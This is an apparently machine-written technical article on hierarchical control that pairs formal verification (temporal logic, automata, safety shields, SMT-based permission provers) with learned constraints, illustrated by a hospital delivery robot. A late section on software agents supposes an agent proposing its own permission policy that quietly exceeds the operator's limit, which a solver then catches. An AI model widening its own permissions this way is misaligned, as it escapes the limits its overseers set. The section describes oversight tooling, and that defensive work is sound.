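# Combining Symbolic Verification with Learned Constraints in Hierarchical Control of AI Systems

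## Levels of decision, formal checks and learned constraints

Many AI systems that act in the world, such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars, make decisions at more than one level, an arrangement engineers call hierarchical control. The upper, or strategic, level works slowly and chooses goals, routes or sequences of subtasks. The lower, or operational, level works fast and chooses the individual actions that carry them out, such as how hard to brake.

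One family of designs protects the two levels differently. At the strategic level, a program performs symbolic verification, which means it checks by logic that a plan obeys a set of written rules. At the operational level, the system has to stay within learned constraints, which are limits that an algorithm has estimated from data, such as records of past failures or of people doing the job well.

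The argument for combining symbolic and learned methods is that each tends to be weak where the other is strong. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a company's account of its own automation system, describes symbolic systems as able to give formal guarantees but brittle in open-ended surroundings. Deep neural networks are good at recognising patterns but fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a vision system trained on summer images may behave differently once the leaves change colour, because it relied on cues that were irrelevant to its task.

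### A delivery robot in a hospital

An imaginary hospital has a delivery robot. The robot's map has six rooms: a pharmacy, a general ward, an isolation ward, a kitchen, a laundry and a disinfection room. Corridors connect them so that the robot can get from any room to any other without crossing a third. The strategic level takes orders and decides which rooms to visit and in what sequence, and the operational level drives the wheels.

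The hospital's one written rule for the robot is that after visiting the isolation ward, it may not enter the kitchen until it has been disinfected. The hospital also has an unwritten norm that the robot must not crowd people in the corridors. Nobody has stated this norm more precisely, but any nurse would notice at once if the robot broke it.

### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model for a system like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines a finite MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function r. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and today is often a neural network. At the robot's strategic level, a state could be the room it is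 in, and an action could be the next room to visit. At the operational level, a state would include the positions and speeds of everybody nearby, and an action would be a steering angle and a speed.

In reinforcement learning the system finds its policy by trial and reward. The goal, in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), as in much of the field, is a policy π that maximises the expected sum

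E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum is a prohibition. A designer who wants one can put a penalty into the reward, and then a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. The alternative is a limit that stands apart from the reward.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The infection rule does not fit this at first, because whether a robot in the pharmacy may go to the kitchen depends on where it was earlier. Here, it is enough to add one yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether the robot has been in the isolation ward since its last disinfection. Six rooms and two answers make twelve combinations. Two of them cannot occur (the isolation ward with "no" and the disinfection room with "yes"), and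 one, the kitchen with "yes", breaks the rule. That leaves nine permitted states with five possible moves from each. Of those 45 moves, exactly four break the rule. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this method, in which a small state machine keeps track of the rule and its state becomes part of the state of the MDP.

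### Where the levels come from

Why not build one controller that does everything? The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, considers a design in which perception feeds a full description of the world into a single reasoning engine, and rejects it. Such a system is too slow, and it is hard to reconcile slow reasoning about goals with the quick reactions that avoiding obstacles requires. The chapter's alternative is a stack of layers, each of which treats the layers beneath it as a kind of virtual body. (It also likens the stack to the fast System 1 and slow System 2 of human psychology.)

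Its worked example is a delivery robot too. The top layer holds a list of named places, looks up the coordinates of the next one, and passes them down with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the target, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something, and reports back only whether the robot has arrived. The top layer therefore has no information about obstacles. This keeps its plans short enough to check, but it also means that checking a plan cannot establish anything about collisions.

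Driving researchers have used the names operational, tactical and strategic for the levels since at least Michon (1985). BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, sorts driving functions by how long they take. Operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as overtaking or choosing a lane, take seconds. Strategic functions take longer, and an earlier version of the entry gives trip scheduling and the choice of destinations as examples. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy for automated vehicles, still uses the division, labelling steering as operational and manoeuvre planning as tactical. Software for automated driving has a similar split into route, behaviour and trajectory planning, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*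 (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) calls a widely adopted pipeline.

Roboticists reached much the same conclusion by trial and error. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts that until about 1985 the dominant design was "sense, plan, act", in which a robot built a model of the world, computed a plan and executed it. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime and invalidate the plan. If one step turned out unexpectedly, the robot carried on with the later steps in the wrong situation, and a researcher had to press the emergency stop. Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture did without plans. Its robots were quick and good at avoiding collisions, but there is no record that the most ambitious of them, a soda-can collector named Herbert, ever completed its task flawlessly.

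Around 1991 at least three groups, working more or less independently, settled on a compromise with three parts. A controller reacts to the sensors, a deliberator does the slow planning, and a sequencer between them picks which behaviour the controller should run. Gat thinks there are three parts because each uses stored information differently. The controller keeps as little of it as possible, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. Gat also accepts that controllers on real robots will sometimes fail, and asks only that they detect their failures so that the parts above can recover.

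Designs with only strategic and operational levels have to divide the tactical level's work between them. The strategic level usually decides the order of subtasks, and the operational level handles whatever happens during a subtask, including manoeuvres like waiting for a stretcher to pass. Usage varies, however, and Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, put the planner at the tactical level and reserve the strategic level for setting goals and rechecking the finished plan. In their example, a planner asked to catch the most fish for the least effort proposes fishing with bombs. A strategic check that considers wider consequences would send that plan back. They suggest neural networks for the operational level because these react quickly.

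### What separates a symbolic check from a learned constraint

A symbolic check needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a model of the system. Manganaris and colleagues describe the central technique, model checking, as an exhaustive exploration of everything the model can do. It ends either in a confirmation that every possible run meets the specification or in a counterexample, a run that violates it. Their illustration is a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at some point. Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. In the hospital, the plan "isolation ward, pharmacy, kitchen" fails the check and "isolation ward, disinfection room, kitchen" passes.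 (A component that blocks offending actions while the system runs is a shield.)

A learned constraint is estimated from data. An algorithm fits a function c(s, a), the expected penalty or risk of taking action a in state s, and the system may take only actions for which c(s, a) is below a threshold d. For the robot, c might be the probability that somebody has to stop or step aside, estimated from a few thousand recorded encounters.

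The infection rule and the crowding norm differ first in where the limit comes from. The infection rule was written down before the hospital bought a robot, and translating it takes one yes-or-no entry. The crowding norm was not written down, and attempts to write it soon fail. A rule of "keep one metre away from people" would prevent the robot from passing anyone in a corridor two metres wide, because a robot 60 centimetres across and a person 50 centimetres across can have at most 90 centimetres between them. A limit of 30 centimetres would let the robot pass, but it would also allow it to pass a visitor on crutches at full speed. How much room people need depends on the robot's speed, whether they have seen it coming, whether they are pushing a bed, and many other factors that are easier to find in recordings than in a rulebook. The hospital can still add a written minimum, such as requiring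 the robot to stop on contact. Learning is for the wide range of behaviour in which the robot bothers people without touching them.

The robot could, in principle, learn the infection rule as well. But it would need examples of trips that broke the rule, and the harm from those trips appears days later, in patients the robot may never encounter.

They also differ in what their correctness depends on. The symbolic check is right if the specification expresses what the hospital wants and the model matches the building. If the disinfectant spray runs dry, the model will still label the robot clean when it leaves the disinfection room. Sileno and colleagues argue that, for software in general, formal verification prevents faults only as far as people have stated the constraints correctly, and that the real environment is always richer than any model of it. A learned constraint's correctness depends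 on how closely its training data resemble the situations the robot meets. Recordings of weekday staff, who know the robot and step aside, are a poor guide to how visitors behave. More testing helps, but it cannot prove the constraint correct. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, state that thresholds calibrated by testing are empirical evidence and not formal guarantees.

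Symbolic checks and learned constraints also fail differently. A correct proof holds without exception within its model, but it guarantees nothing outside it. Suppose building work closes a corridor, and the detour from the isolation ward to the pharmacy leads through the kitchen. The plan "isolation ward, pharmacy" still passes the check because the model doesn't include the detour, so the robot rolls through the kitchen contaminated on every trip. A learned constraint fails occasionally, and more often in situations unlike its training data. If it misjudges one encounter in a thousand and the robot meets 300 people a day, the robot crowds somebody about twice a week. These errors are also harder to trace, because a learned constraint produces a number, whereas a failed symbolic check produces a sequence of rooms that a person can read. The network's own confidence isn't a reliable warning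 either, since Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a network can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen.

### The combination and its neighbours

A hierarchical controller combines symbolic verification with learned constraints if it meets two conditions. Its strategic level may issue a plan only if a check shows that the plan satisfies a specification φ in a model M. Its operational level, given a subtask g, chooses actions by a policy π(a | s, g) under a limit c(s, a) ≤ d estimated from data.

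The usual reason for putting the proof at the top level is that there are fewer cases to check. Twelve combinations of room and history are easy to check one by one, but the possible positions and speeds of people in a corridor are not. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks now used in robots and vehicles. They advise engineers to verify the parts and interfaces for which correctness can be stated precisely, rather than try to prove the whole model correct. They also describe a "symbolic–physical gap", where information can be lost when sensor readings become symbols and again when decisions about symbols become movements. Hu and colleagues report that road vehicles are often arranged differently, with learning at the upper level and conventional methods below as a safeguard.

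An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering commands. It may drive very well, but it has no separate plan to check. Hu and colleagues consider formal safety verification of such systems extremely challenging, because it is hard to guarantee what an opaque network will do in rare cases.

Hierarchical learning without checks is a closer relative. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an upper policy proposes subgoals and a lower policy pursues them, and safety at both levels comes from one learned cost model. The upper policy trains by minimising a loss with three terms:

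L = −Q + β₁·L_adj + β₂·L_safety

Q is the reward the policy expects from a subgoal, L_adj keeps subgoals within reach, and L_safety depends on a score between 0 and 1 from the cost model. Safety is one weighted term in a sum, so no subgoal is ruled out, and a high enough expected reward can outweigh a poor safety score. The paper also describes a failure that has little to do with the cost model's accuracy. The upper policy may pick a subgoal that is safe in itself but lies behind an obstacle, leaving the lower policy to find a long way round.

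Neurosymbolic AI is a much wider field. Grosvenor and colleagues describe its general aim as keeping "the adaptability of learning while recovering the verifiability of symbolic reasoning". It does not require two levels of control, or even a check. Manganaris and colleagues describe many methods in which a state machine built from the specification gives rewards during training whenever the robot makes progress towards satisfying it. This combines logic with learning and makes compliance more likely, but it does not by itself prove anything about the finished policy.

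Software agents have the same structure as the robot. When a user asks for a monthly report, a language model drafts a plan and then carries it out through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to open a file or send a message. The rule "Send nothing outside the company until a manager has approved it" has the same logical form as the infection rule. Judging whether a message to a customer is too pushy is more like judging crowding. In GURU, planning agents sit at the top of the hierarchy, agents that operate software sit at the bottom, and a symbolic rules engine checks every consequential action before it reaches a tool. The engine checks individual tool calls, which are lower in the hierarchy than the hospital robot's route.

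## Checking strategic decisions by formal methods

A formal check needs a specification φ, a model M, and a procedure that compares them. For the hospital robot, φ is the infection rule, M is the map of six rooms, and the procedure is a program that follows the robot's possible moves through the map. If the program finds no violation, the result is a theorem that every behaviour of the model meets the specification, written M ⊨ φ. A behaviour is a whole sequence of states, which may be infinite. A thousand test drives would give evidence about a thousand sequences, while the theorem covers every sequence in the model, including those nobody thought to test.

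Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, a search for one sequence that violates the specification. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification.

Besides a map, the model needs labels for each state, which are the basic facts that are true in it. The specification can refer only to these labels. The infection rule needs three: i (the robot is in the isolation ward), k (it is in the kitchen) and d (it is in the disinfection room). All three labels are false in the pharmacy, the general ward and the laundry, so the rule makes no distinction between those rooms.

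### The infection rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic has "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), which are enough for statements about a single moment. The infection rule is about the order of events, so it needs a temporal logic. The standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for describing later states in a sequence.

| Operator | True at a given moment if | Example for the robot |
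|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next moment | X d: the next room is the disinfection room |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later moment | F k: the robot gets to the kitchen sooner or later |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later moment | G ¬k: the robot never enters the kitchen |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that | ¬k U d: no kitchen before disinfection, and disinfection does happen |

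The operators can be nested. G F p, "always eventually p", means that however late it is, p will still happen again, so p happens infinitely often. With this, the office robot from the previous section gets the specification

G F O₁ ∧ G F O₂ ∧ G(busy → ¬C) ∧ F B

for its two offices, its conference room C and its break room B.

The infection rule requires a robot that has been in the isolation ward to keep out of the kitchen until it has been disinfected. The formula i → (¬k U d) fails to express this in two ways. First, an LTL formula is evaluated at the start of the sequence, so a robot that begins its day in the pharmacy satisfies it whatever it does afterwards. Putting G in front of the whole formula fixes this by applying the rule at every step, and therefore after every visit to the isolation ward. Second, U requires disinfection to eventually take place, so a robot that visited the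 isolation ward and then broke down permanently in the laundry would violate the formula even if it never entered the kitchen.

The cure for the second fault is a "weak until", W, which drops the requirement. The formula p W q is short for (p U q) ∨ G p: either p holds until q does, or p holds for ever. The finished rule is

G( i → (¬k W d) )

Here a person did the translation from English. Getting a program to do it reliably is a separate problem.

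Choosing W over U also makes violations detectable. A robot that breaks the W version does so at a definite moment, when it rolls into the kitchen. Nobody could ever catch a robot breaking the U version by failing to get disinfected, because however long it has sat in the laundry, it might still go and get disinfected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Such a specification can rule out certain states, such as a water level below one litre, or involve memory, as in "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds".

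LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. A hospital that wants the robot back at its charger every 20 minutes needs something like signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to the operators and applies them to measured quantities such as distances. For example, F[0,20] p means that p holds at some point in the next 20 minutes. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use it for requirements such as a drone regularly visiting a charging station that may be moving. Their method enforces the requirement both during and after training, but it assumes that the drone can immediately move in any direction and that the station's top speed is known. The infection rule has no deadline, so LTL is enough for it.

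### From the formula to an automaton

A program can't read an endless sequence to the end, but it can translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads the robot's rooms one at a time. Three states are enough for the infection rule. The table gives the automaton's next state for each room the robot enters.

| Current state | Isolation ward | Disinfection room | Kitchen | Any other room |
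|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violation | Contaminated |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

There is no way out of the violation state. Disinfecting the robot after it has been in the kitchen doesn't undo the visit.

Every LTL formula has a corresponding automaton, but not all are this simple. For example, there is no single moment at which "keep returning to both offices" is violated. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state automaton for this formula, which accepts a sequence only if the sequence takes the automaton through one marked state infinitely often.

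To check plans, the program runs the map and the automaton side by side and tracks pairs of a room and an automaton state, such as "laundry, contaminated". Six rooms and three automaton states make 18 pairs. Twelve of these are not violations, and they match the combinations of room and history from the previous section, including its nine permitted states.

Suppose the robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to the isolation ward, bring used linen from there to the laundry, and then carry lunches from the kitchen to the general ward. The obvious plan is to visit the rooms in that order. The automaton starts clean in the pharmacy, becomes contaminated in the isolation ward, stays contaminated in the laundry, and enters the violation state in the kitchen. The plan therefore fails, and the sequence of rooms up to the kitchen is the counterexample.

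A second plan sends the robot through the disinfection room between the laundry and the kitchen. The automaton returns to its clean state before the robot collects the lunches, so the plan passes. An infection-control nurse might object that a contaminated robot has driven through the laundry, but the proof does not cover this because nobody wrote a rule about the laundry.

### Checking a plan, synthesising one, or enforcing the rule

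Checking a single plan in this model takes one table lookup per room. To establish that the planner can never issue a plan that breaks the rule, the program has to explore every pair that the planner's choices can lead to. If the planner can send the robot anywhere, the program soon finds the shortest counterexample, "isolation ward, kitchen".

A program can also use the same pairs to construct a plan, which is called synthesis. It searches outward from the robot's current pair, discards every branch that enters the violation state, and stops when it reaches the goal, so the resulting plan needs no further check. For a contaminated robot in the laundry that needs to get to the kitchen, the search returns "disinfection room, kitchen".

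Planning gets harder when other people or machines can interfere, since a fixed list of rooms to visit may be useless after the first surprise. Reactive synthesis produces a strategy that includes a response to everything the environment might do. Manganaris and colleagues trace it to work on programs that continuously receive inputs, and roboticists later adapted it for controllers. Sometimes no strategy exists. If the disinfection room were locked, for example, a contaminated robot with lunches to deliver would have no correct strategy, and it is better for the hospital to find this out by computer before the robot gets stuck in a corridor.

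Synthesis is less convenient when the designer also cares about things that are hard to specify. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, keeping to the correct lane and stopping at red lights are easy to express in temporal logic, but a learning algorithm can pick up a particular passenger's preferred balance of speed and smoothness more easily than a designer can write it down. They therefore let the learner choose actions and add a shield, which steps in only when a choice could lead to a violation of the specification.

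### How to compute a shield

A shield has to block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that break the rule immediately. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Shielding therefore requires identifying in advance the states from which a violation is still avoidable.

Let T(s, a) be the set of states that might follow when the controller takes action a in state s. There can be several, because the environment may have a say in what happens. The computation starts with all the states that are not violations and shrinks this set round by round:

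W₀ = all non-violating states

Wₙ₊₁ = the states s in Wₙ that have at least one action a with T(s, a) ⊆ Wₙ

In each round, the program keeps a state only if some action there has all its possible outcomes in the current set. It stops when a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many states. W is the set that remains. The shield then allows action a in state s exactly when all the possible outcomes are in W, that is, when T(s, a) ⊆ W.

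A controller that starts in W and takes only allowed actions never leaves W, and it always has an allowed action because states without one were removed. The shield is also no stricter than necessary. If round n removed a state, the environment can cause a violation from that state within n moves, whatever the controller does. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call such a strategy maximally permissive, meaning that it disables an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

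On the six-room map, the computation ends immediately. All nine permitted states remain because each has a harmless move, and the shield blocks only the four moves into the kitchen from a contaminated state.

Now suppose the hospital installs a goods lift from the general ward to the laundry. Staff on other floors can call it, so a robot that boards it sometimes ends up in the cellar, whose only exit leads into the kitchen. The robot can be in the cellar clean or contaminated, so there are now eleven non-violating states. The first round removes "cellar, contaminated", because the model has no action for standing still and the only move from that state is a violation. The second round removes nothing, because a contaminated robot in the general ward can still go to the disinfection room. So W has ten states, and the shield forbids a contaminated robot to board the lift. A filter that looked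 only one move ahead would have let it board, because riding in a lift breaks no rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Combining the specification with the model of the tank gives 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

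Both limits can be checked by hand. Three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres, which takes the tank from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and overflow. Three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, which leaves 1 litre if the tank held 4 but empties it if it held 3. Nobody had to work out these limits beforehand, because they follow from the rules and the flow rates.

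The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The controller wins by definition if the environment does something that the model rules out, so the guarantee covers only behavior that the model allows. If the tank leaked, which the model rules out, the proof would still be correct, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

A shield can sit before the controller and give it a list of allowed actions, or sit after it and replace unsafe actions. The second arrangement works even with a finished controller that was never designed for a shield. If the shield is present during training, the designer has to decide how to reward the learner when the shield replaces its action. The learner can receive a penalty for its original choice or the reward for the substituted action. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions.

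### Shields in practice

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 on the water tank and three other simulated tasks: a robot on a grid, a car driving round a block, and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The grid robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, and in one version it was not allowed to stand on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shields for the tank, the grids and the car took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield did not change the score, but it stopped the submarine from breaking the rules about when to surface.

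The shielded learners also tended to learn faster, even though a shield restricts what they can try. Much of what it rules out is not worth trying, and a learner that submits several actions in order of preference can learn about more than one of them in a single step. In one grid world, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score that the shielded learner did.

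The conditions in these experiments were favorable. The grid-world shields came from an exact model of the grid. In Seaquest, the learner had only the screen image, while the shield got depth and oxygen readings directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need working gauges to supply those readings. The experiments support the claim that a correct shield can add little overhead and need not hurt performance, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to obtain a correct model.

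Nine years later, modelling is still the hard part. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory, which they attribute partly to a lack of convenient tools. To their knowledge, their shield generator, Tempest, was the only one for environments with chance events, and users had to run it from a command line and connect its output to their training software by hand. Their new library, TempestPy, lets researchers do all of this in Python, which most of the field already uses.

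The user supplies a model that keeps only the features relevant to safety, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. For each action in each state, the tool computes the chance of a violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It labels the action unsafe if that chance exceeds the threshold. While the system runs, a function written by the user translates each observation into a state of the model, and the library looks up which actions are allowed there. A user who wants a worst-case guarantee can let an adversary decide events that the model would otherwise leave to chance. If the adversary decides all of them, each risk is either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0 gives the deterministic shield derived above. If some events are still left to chance, a threshold between 0 and 1 gives a probabilistic shield,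 which accepts some risk in exchange for more freedom. The library writes the model automatically for the small grid worlds it includes, but the user has to write it for any other environment.

### What a solver can prove about a software agent's permissions

Software agents need permission to read files, contact servers and change records. An operator usually states these permissions in a permission policy, a list of access rules unrelated to the policies of reinforcement learning. An agent that works for days will keep needing new permissions. Watson (2026) argues in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* that reviewing permissions breaks down at this scale. Watson also describes a prover that the chip company NVIDIA has built into OpenShell, its software for running agents in isolation.

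Provers of this kind rely on satisfiability solvers. A solver takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. It either returns such values or reports that none exist. In the basic version, called SAT, each unknown is either true or false. SMT solvers, of which Z3 is among the best known, also handle unknowns that are numbers or text.

To prove that something never happens, one asks the solver for a case in which it does. Take an imaginary agent that writes a company's monthly report. Its operator has decided that it may read anything on the finance server but may write only to addresses that begin with "/reports/". The agent runs into an error and proposes a new permission policy for itself. Let r stand for any request whatsoever:

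- limit(r): r is a read, or r is a write to an address that begins with "/reports/"
- policy(r): r is a read, or r is a write to an address that begins with "/rep"

The solver checks whether any r satisfies policy(r) ∧ ¬limit(r), meaning that the new policy permits r but the operator's limit forbids it. A tired reviewer might well approve the policy, but the solver could return a write to "/repayments/" as a counterexample. If the agent corrects its policy to "/reports/", the same query has no solution, which proves that the policy stays within the limit for all of the infinitely many possible addresses.

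According to NVIDIA, its prover either establishes that the agent's permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies a specific action that exceeds it. The prover also accounts for access that outside service providers add, which is easy to miss when reading a policy by eye. A separate supervisor program, which the agent cannot influence, then checks the agent's requests against the policy as they arrive.

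Other companies have built similar tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier based on Z3 for access rules written in its Common Expression Language. The concern is that agents now write such rules themselves, and an agent may produce a rule that passes the existing tests but fails on everything else. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a policy language called Cedar. One program evaluates each of an agent's requests before the agent gets access to a tool, and another analyses the policies mathematically while people are still writing them. OpenShell also began moving to Cedar in November 2026. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives as one reason that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, which means that a program can always reach an answer.

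Such a proof is in one way stronger than a check of a plan, because it holds for every plan the agent might produce, including foolish and malicious ones, as long as the supervisor works correctly. But it covers only what the agent is permitted to do. The report agent can still put everybody's salary into a file under "/reports/" without exceeding its permissions. And if a badly designed server deletes a record whenever somebody reads it, the proof is still correct even though the record is lost.

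The example also judges each request by itself, so it cannot express a rule about order, such as "send nothing outside the company until a manager has approved it". Like the robot's infection rule, such a rule requires memory of earlier events. Raman includes temporal policies in the future work for OpenShell.

A solver can handle the order of events if someone writes out the time steps. For the robot, let rₜ be the room at step t, and let cₜ be true if the robot is contaminated at that step. In the formula, cₜ₊₁ is true exactly when rₜ₊₁ is the isolation ward, or when cₜ is true and rₜ₊₁ is not the disinfection room. Further conditions describe how the planner chooses rooms. The solver then checks whether cₜ is true and rₜ₊₁ is the kitchen at any step. With ten moves, it covers all of the nearly ten million routes from a given room without going through them one by one.

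### How the number of states grows

Exhaustive methods are hard to scale because each addition to a model multiplies the number of states. The robot's map has twelve combinations of room and contamination. If the hospital has ten doors that may each be open or locked, the doors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations, and the model has 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 states. If the hospital adds three more robots and plans for all four together, the model has 12⁴ × 1,024, or about 21 million, states.

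Rules also multiply the number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the sizes of the model and the specification's automaton are both factors in the size of a shield. Ten independent rules of the form "after A, no B until C" need one bit of memory each, so together they multiply the number of states by 1,024. Solvers and other symbolic techniques often avoid listing states individually, so they can handle models far too large to enumerate. But no known method is fast on every formula, and a small change to a model can turn a check that takes seconds into one that doesn't finish.

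Even so, a computer can handle 21 million states. The operational level has far more. A corridor 50 metres long and 2 metres wide, divided into 10-centimetre squares, has 10,000 possible positions. If each of five people can occupy any position and face any of eight directions, there are 80,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²⁴, combinations, even without accounting for speed.

The problem gets worse when the limits also cover speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Cano and colleagues study such limits for systems whose states record only positions. Calculating speed takes two successive positions, acceleration three and jerk four. They show that a shield for the jerk limit can work by storing the last three positions, and prove that in general it needs all three. On a grid of 10,000 squares, that makes 10¹² possible histories. To reduce the work, they apply the limits in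 order, starting with speed. Once the speed limit has ruled out jumping from one end of the corridor to the other, the program doesn't have to consider the acceleration of a robot that does so. This saves a great deal of computation in their experiments, but the number of histories still grows with each higher-order limit.

Formal checks stay computationally feasible mostly by leaving out detail. In the driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner had the car's exact position and heading on a field of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield used only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, because nothing else mattered for avoiding crashes. Somebody had to find that simplification and make sure it was sound. At the strategic level, much of this work is already done, because a planner that represents locations as rooms doesn't need coordinates.

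## Turning rules in ordinary language into checkable specifications

A plan can be correctly verified against the wrong rule. A proof of M ⊨ φ shows that a model satisfies a formula, but hospitals write their rules in sentences. A person or program has to translate "after visiting the isolation ward, the robot may not enter the kitchen until it has been disinfected" into G( i → (¬k W d) ), and this translation can go wrong in three places.

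Even when the formula expresses the rule perfectly, the rule may not cover everything the hospital was worried about. Suppose a nurse carries a bag of used linen out of the isolation ward and puts it on the robot in the corridor. The robot has not visited the isolation ward, so the rule allows it to collect lunches from the kitchen with the bag still on board.

Translating a rule into a formula can change its meaning. Suppose the hospital words its rule as a permission: "The robot may enter the kitchen except when it is contaminated." Let c mean that the robot is contaminated, and m that the kitchen door will open for it. The formula G(c → ¬m) expresses the prohibition. It is easy to write G(¬c → m) instead, which requires the door to open for a clean robot but also lets it open for a contaminated one, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false.

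A symbol can stand for the wrong thing even when the rule and the formula are both right. During a norovirus outbreak, the hospital turns the general ward into a second isolation ward. In the robot's software, i is true in only the original isolation ward, so the robot is still labeled "clean" when it leaves the general ward and drives to the kitchen.

In each case the check passes, but the robot still carries germs into the kitchen. An infection-control nurse might think of the linen bag but probably wouldn't spot the faulty implication. A logician who spotted it would have no reason to know about the outbreak.

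### From a sentence to a formula

Researchers who automate this work usually divide it into steps. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) calls the first step lifting. A program finds the phrases that refer to facts or actions and replaces them with placeholders, as in "after p₁, not p₂ until p₃". Translation then turns the result into a logical formula, here G( p₁ → (¬p₂ W p₃) ). Grounding links each placeholder to something in the system, so p₁ might become at(isolation_ward). The paper found that existing programs were reliable at lifting and translation but less reliable at grounding. Many published scores above 90% had measured only the accuracy of the formula with its placeholders, before grounding.

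Such a formula may have the right structure and still be useless. *GinSign* (Walker et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot told in English to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. F(p₁ ∧ F p₂) captures the order, but nobody can check it until p₁ becomes search(backpack) and p₂ becomes deliver(backpack, loading_dock). The paper's program, also called GinSign, picks the action first and then fills in objects and places of the right type. For a robot with ten actions, each involving one of 50 items and one of six rooms, choosing everything at once would mean considering 10 × 50 × 6 = 3,000 candidates, while choosing in turn means considering only 10 + 50 + 6 = 66. GinSign's finished formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones in 95.5% of cases, about 1.4 times the best earlier result. This kind of score doesn't cover the norovirus outbreak, though, because the words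 "isolation ward" still match the software's symbol for them even though the building has changed.

Accuracy on translation alone depends heavily on the sentences being translated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that *Req2LTL*, a system built on the language model GPT-4o, got between 94.5% and 96.7% of formulas exactly right on three standard collections, where the formulas are short and regular. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used 15 messier requirements from seven real software documents. Six general-purpose models, given two worked examples, translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

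| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

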